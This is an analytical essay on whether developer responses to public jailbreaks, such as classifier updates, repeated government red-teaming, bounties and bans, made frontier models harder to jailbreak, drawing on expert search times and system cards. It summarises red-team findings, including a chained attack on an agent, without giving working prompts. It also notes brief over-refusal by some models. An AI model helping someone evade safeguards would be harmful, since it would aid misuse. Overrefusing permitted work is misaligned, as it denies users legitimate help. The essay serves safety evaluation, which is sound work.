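Counting the jailbreaks people post after each launch would be much easier, but the count can mislead in both directions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Xander Davies points out that models look very easy to break on Twitter and very hard to break in some companies' papers. Both impressions can be correct because protection varies so much by subject. With one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone could post a toxic answer from that model on launch day without testing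 its biology safeguards.

The number of posts also depends on how many people are trying. If a developer makes jailbreaks 40 times as hard to find, but the next launch attracts 40 times as much effort, the number of posts will stay about the same. If researchers start reporting privately or sign confidentiality agreements, the number will fall even though the model is no harder to break. People also rarely post about failed attempts, so there is no total to compare the successes with.

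Some posts are wrong about what they show. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic concluded Fable 5 had not written some of the answers in the viral post of June 2026. A simple tally would still count that post as a break of Fable 5.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of expert effort, comparing two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, which got past the safeguards on 98% of the institute's biological misuse requests. For the second, an expert spent more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, developing a new and more complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

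The institute does not name the models or their developers. It says the progress followed new layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Companies had also put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. But the institute does not say which of these changes applied to the second model, so outsiders can't credit the improvement to any one of them.

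The 40-fold figure also compares two different tasks. The ten minutes for the first model covers only finding and using an attack that someone else had already invented. If inventing it had taken three hours, the time needed to break a model from scratch would have risen from about three hours to seven, little more than double. A developer could produce much of the 40-fold increase just by blocking every jailbreak that is already public. That would be worth doing because it stops people who can only copy attacks, but it would not make it much harder for an expert to invent a new one.

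Each model also has only one search time, and luck strongly affects how long a search takes. If an expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, and the two models were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first (420 minutes against 10) about once in 43 tries. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Assuming the same constant chance per minute for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Davies calls search time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

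Even so, the change since the institute's early tests is hard to dismiss. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in 2024 tests, basic attacks drew harmful answers from four models in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers tried each attack five times.

### One model, two subjects

The AI Security Institute published three other comparisons of the time its experts needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak:

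| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, both attacked on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, attacked on two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended hosted one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The comparison within one model is the most useful for working out causes. The experts were attacking the same model from the same developer, so a smarter model can't explain the 30-fold gap. The gap probably exists both because the developer concentrated its safeguards on biology and because biology is easier to protect. Fewer people have a harmless reason to ask the biology questions that a strict classifier would block.

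The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better without extra safeguards. It used data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents from six developers. A model's score on a test of PhD-level science explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker monitoring system can't follow its conversations. The competition did not measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, but it is decent evidence that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to prevent jailbreaks.

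### Four months of testing and repair

In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a repeated cycle in which the institute broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week and continued the work through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

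OpenAI gave the testers far more access than any customer has. They could use unreleased safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, read the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and see the reasoning of the systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI also turned off individual protections so the testers could examine the others separately.

The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product itself, corrected how its systems enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further in areas where they were weak. Some of the product flaws had let harmful content enter or leave without any moderation check, so retraining a classifier would not have fixed them.

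The institute judged that OpenAI had substantially strengthened the full system. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags along the way. OpenAI had disabled bans for them, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The judgement comes from experts who knew the system well, but OpenAI reported it and did not publish how long the searches took at the beginning and end of the four months.

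OpenAI worked faster with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, because the flaws were of a different kind. In July CAISI found two conventional security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, while Anthropic may have needed 18 days for its June 2026 classifier.

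Anthropic was also working with the US and UK governments. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. This may be partly why Anthropic later built an exchange classifier, which reads a question and its answer together.

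A public post gives a developer much less information than expert testing does. It usually contains one successful technique and a few answers, so the developer has to guess which variants people will try next. Expert testers attack the repaired system, so the developer learns within days whether the repair stops more than the original wording. No one publicly tested a fix for Pliny's GPT-4o prompt this way. A developer could still properly test a fix for a public jailbreak by giving both to expert testers.

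### More blocking, but still broken within hours

Repeated testing has had less visible success against cyber jailbreaks. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since. By July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as discovering flaws and developing exploits, and they did not seem to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks.

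Blocking ten times as much activity clearly didn't make the model ten times as hard for experts to break. Much of what a classifier blocks presumably comes from people who aren't trying very hard or have a harmless purpose.

OpenAI made most of its improvements to the systems around the model. When it tested the model alone against attackers that adapt over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. A ChatGPT version released in August also performed about as well as its recent predecessors, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The company calls these results "directional rather than definitive", partly because it is still changing the test.

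It isn't obvious why the same approach seemed to work better for biology in 2025. OpenAI had spent less time on its cyber safeguards, and harmless and harmful requests overlap more in cybersecurity. The published results also aren't directly comparable. The institute described how much harder its biology work had become, while for cyber OpenAI reported only that the institute kept succeeding. The last cyber jailbreak may have taken the institute's experts much longer than the first, but OpenAI did not give times for each round.

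### Did GPT-6 Astra change the picture?

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better than its predecessors on the model's own resistance. OpenAI gives the share of attacks from a fixed set that each model refused:

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
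| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI built the set to beat its earlier models, so the table exaggerates the gap between them and Astra, but the gap is probably partly real. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. GPT-6 Sol and Luna improved greatly too, even though they are cheaper and less capable than Astra, which suggests that the new training mattered more than capability. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests in general.

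SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, sent Astra, with its safeguards on, a set of biology requests that a safe model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. Most of the requests were not jailbreaks, so the results are better evidence that Astra is stricter than that it is harder to trick.

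The private red-teaming firms' results are harder to compare because OpenAI changed the test between GPT-5.6 and Astra. Four firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, while OpenAI had to fix several problems found by the four firms that tested GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, a technique passed the first screening if it produced forbidden answers to several requests. For Astra, OpenAI assessed how much forbidden behaviour a technique unlocked and then how well the model still performed. The GPT-5.6 testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning, while OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions for Astra's testers. The firms may have found fewer serious jailbreaks because Astra is more resistant to them, because the criteria were stricter, or because the testers had less information.

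OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing does not include a test by the UK institute. Repeating the GPT-5.6 exercise with the same experts and access would have provided much better evidence than any of these comparisons.

### Claude Fable 5 and its successor

Anthropic reported a large improvement in its cyber safeguards before anyone had publicly jailbroken Fable 5. SC Media describes an automated attacker that attempted offensive cybersecurity tasks over 400 turns and could go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

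In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal ones. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent with a true average of about one every 330 hours. This figure isn't directly comparable to the institute's seven hours, because bounty participants generally have less skill and access than the institute's experts.

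Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which also drew on tests by the UK institute and the company's own staff, concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The narrow jailbreak that Amazon found that week is consistent with this. The low attack rate also required Fable 5's wide safety margin, which is a drawback.

Anthropic's next model provides only weak evidence about whether fewer or harder breaks followed the June response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic apparently reduced the disruption to ordinary users without a critical failure, which is encouraging. But critical is the highest level on Anthropic's severity scale, so there may have been less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic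 had not found a critical jailbreak of Fable 5 either.

Anthropic had also changed what it was trying to prevent. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, whereas Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems until Amazon's researchers found a way around the refusal. Some of what required a jailbreak in June was therefore allowed by September, so the number of known jailbreaks could fall even if the safeguards were no stronger.

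### Developers that did less, and open-weight models

Models with weaker safeguards give a rough idea of what happens when a developer does less. In the AI Security Institute's comparison of two developers, the less protected model took 30 minutes to break, compared with 20 minutes for an open-weight model. The ability to patch a hosted model apparently helps little if the developer rarely uses it. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four leading models show a similarly wide gap.

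A developer that says nothing publicly may still have acted. Grok models became more resistant to a reported jailbreak even though the researchers received only an automated reply. The institute does not say how the developer with weaker protection in its comparison had responded to earlier reports, so the 30-minute result shows the effect of weak protection in general.

Open-weight models are an imperfect comparison too, because attackers can easily remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any separate classifier. The 15-fold gap therefore reflects both protection that was missing from the start and the lack of later repairs. Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbreak exposes less of it. The institute mentions early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove such material.

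The institute also cites estimates from 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who fails to jailbreak a hosted model may therefore be able to wait for an open one with similar abilities. Even a response that makes jailbreaks far harder may mainly give defenders time to fix software, prepare for new threats and use the same abilities themselves.

### Grading the responses

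The table below grades the evidence that each response made the next jailbreak harder. "Measured" means someone tested new or altered attacks with and without the response, or before and after it. "Suggestive" means the results suggest the response helped, but other changes could explain them.

| Response | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silent patch | Measured, but mostly unfavourable | Posted prompts stopped working, while newly generated ones often still succeeded |
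| Classifier update | Measured in experiments; suggestive for live products | Retraining stopped most altered attacks, but researchers had written those attacks in advance |
| Repeated testing and repair | Suggestive | Experts reported much stronger biology safeguards, but kept breaking the cyber ones |
| New refusal training in the next model | Suggestive | Astra resisted attackers kept out of its training, but OpenAI gave no expert search times |
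| Account ban | Suggestive | Testers set off many flags while searching, although OpenAI had disabled their bans |
| Payment or consultation | Suggestive | Outsiders supplied attacks for other repairs, but there is no comparison without them |
| Takedown | Absent | Removing a shared copy does not change the model |
| Public statement | Absent | A statement does not change the safeguards |
| Withdrawal | Absent | It stops all use for a time, but does not show how the model will resist after it returns |
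| Restricted access | Absent | Developers have shown that it limits capabilities, not that it makes the public version harder to jailbreak |
| No action | Suggestive of continued weakness | Less protected models were much easier to break, but they differed in other ways |

A response graded "absent" can still be useful. Withdrawing Fable 5 and removing GODMODE both made a known jailbreak harder to use, but a developer cannot predict from either what will happen when a skilled person next attacks the model.

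Classifier updates have the best evidence, mostly because researchers can isolate them by retraining only the classifier and running identical attacks against the old and new versions. A test of a company's whole response is more realistic but usually includes several changes. OpenAI's retest of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's 99% blocking rate for the Amazon technique don't count as "measured" here, because neither involved a search for a new jailbreak.

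The evidence for bans would be stronger if developers measured how many accounts an attacker loses while searching for a jailbreak. That number could fall if attackers learned to try their ideas on other models first, where the developer can't see the tests.

Bounties are useful mainly for finding attacks and testing the defences. If nobody claims a prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract the best people. More bounty hours don't by themselves make a model harder to break, because the developer still has to fix what testers find.

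### Did the responses cause the improvement?

Experts needed much longer to break some models than others, and there is fairly good evidence that targeted safeguards caused much of the difference. Comparing two subjects within one model rules out several other explanations, and the competition data suggest that greater capability alone contributes little. It is much harder to show that responses to public jailbreaks were the cause.

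New dangers in the models may have been a bigger reason than earlier jailbreaks for developers to spend so much on most of these safeguards. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections after concluding that the model might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability, and its own rules then required stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic gave Fable 5 its wide safety margin before launch, when there was no public jailbreak of that model. Earlier jailbreaks probably helped both companies decide what to build.

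The attackers were also changing. Davies says the institute develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, and OpenAI's private testers learn more about its systems with each launch. If attackers become twice as efficient between two tests and still need the same seven hours, the second model is about twice as hard to break. The published times could therefore understate the improvement, including for GPT-5.6. They could also overstate it if a developer has prepared for one team's usual methods, because a different team might break the model much faster.

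Definitions also differ. The institute uses "universal" for jailbreaks that extract accurate answers across a range of requests, while developers set their own thresholds for breadth and severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still calling for a shared severity standard, and its own scale was an early draft. OpenAI warns that safety scores from its different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test data.

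Finally, developers decide much of what the public sees, because they choose which tests to describe and whether to report the hours involved. They do publish some bad news, such as OpenAI's report that the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. The institute withholds the names of the models in its most informative comparisons, so the public knows that one model took about 40 times as long to break as another, but not which company made it or what that company had done in the previous six months.
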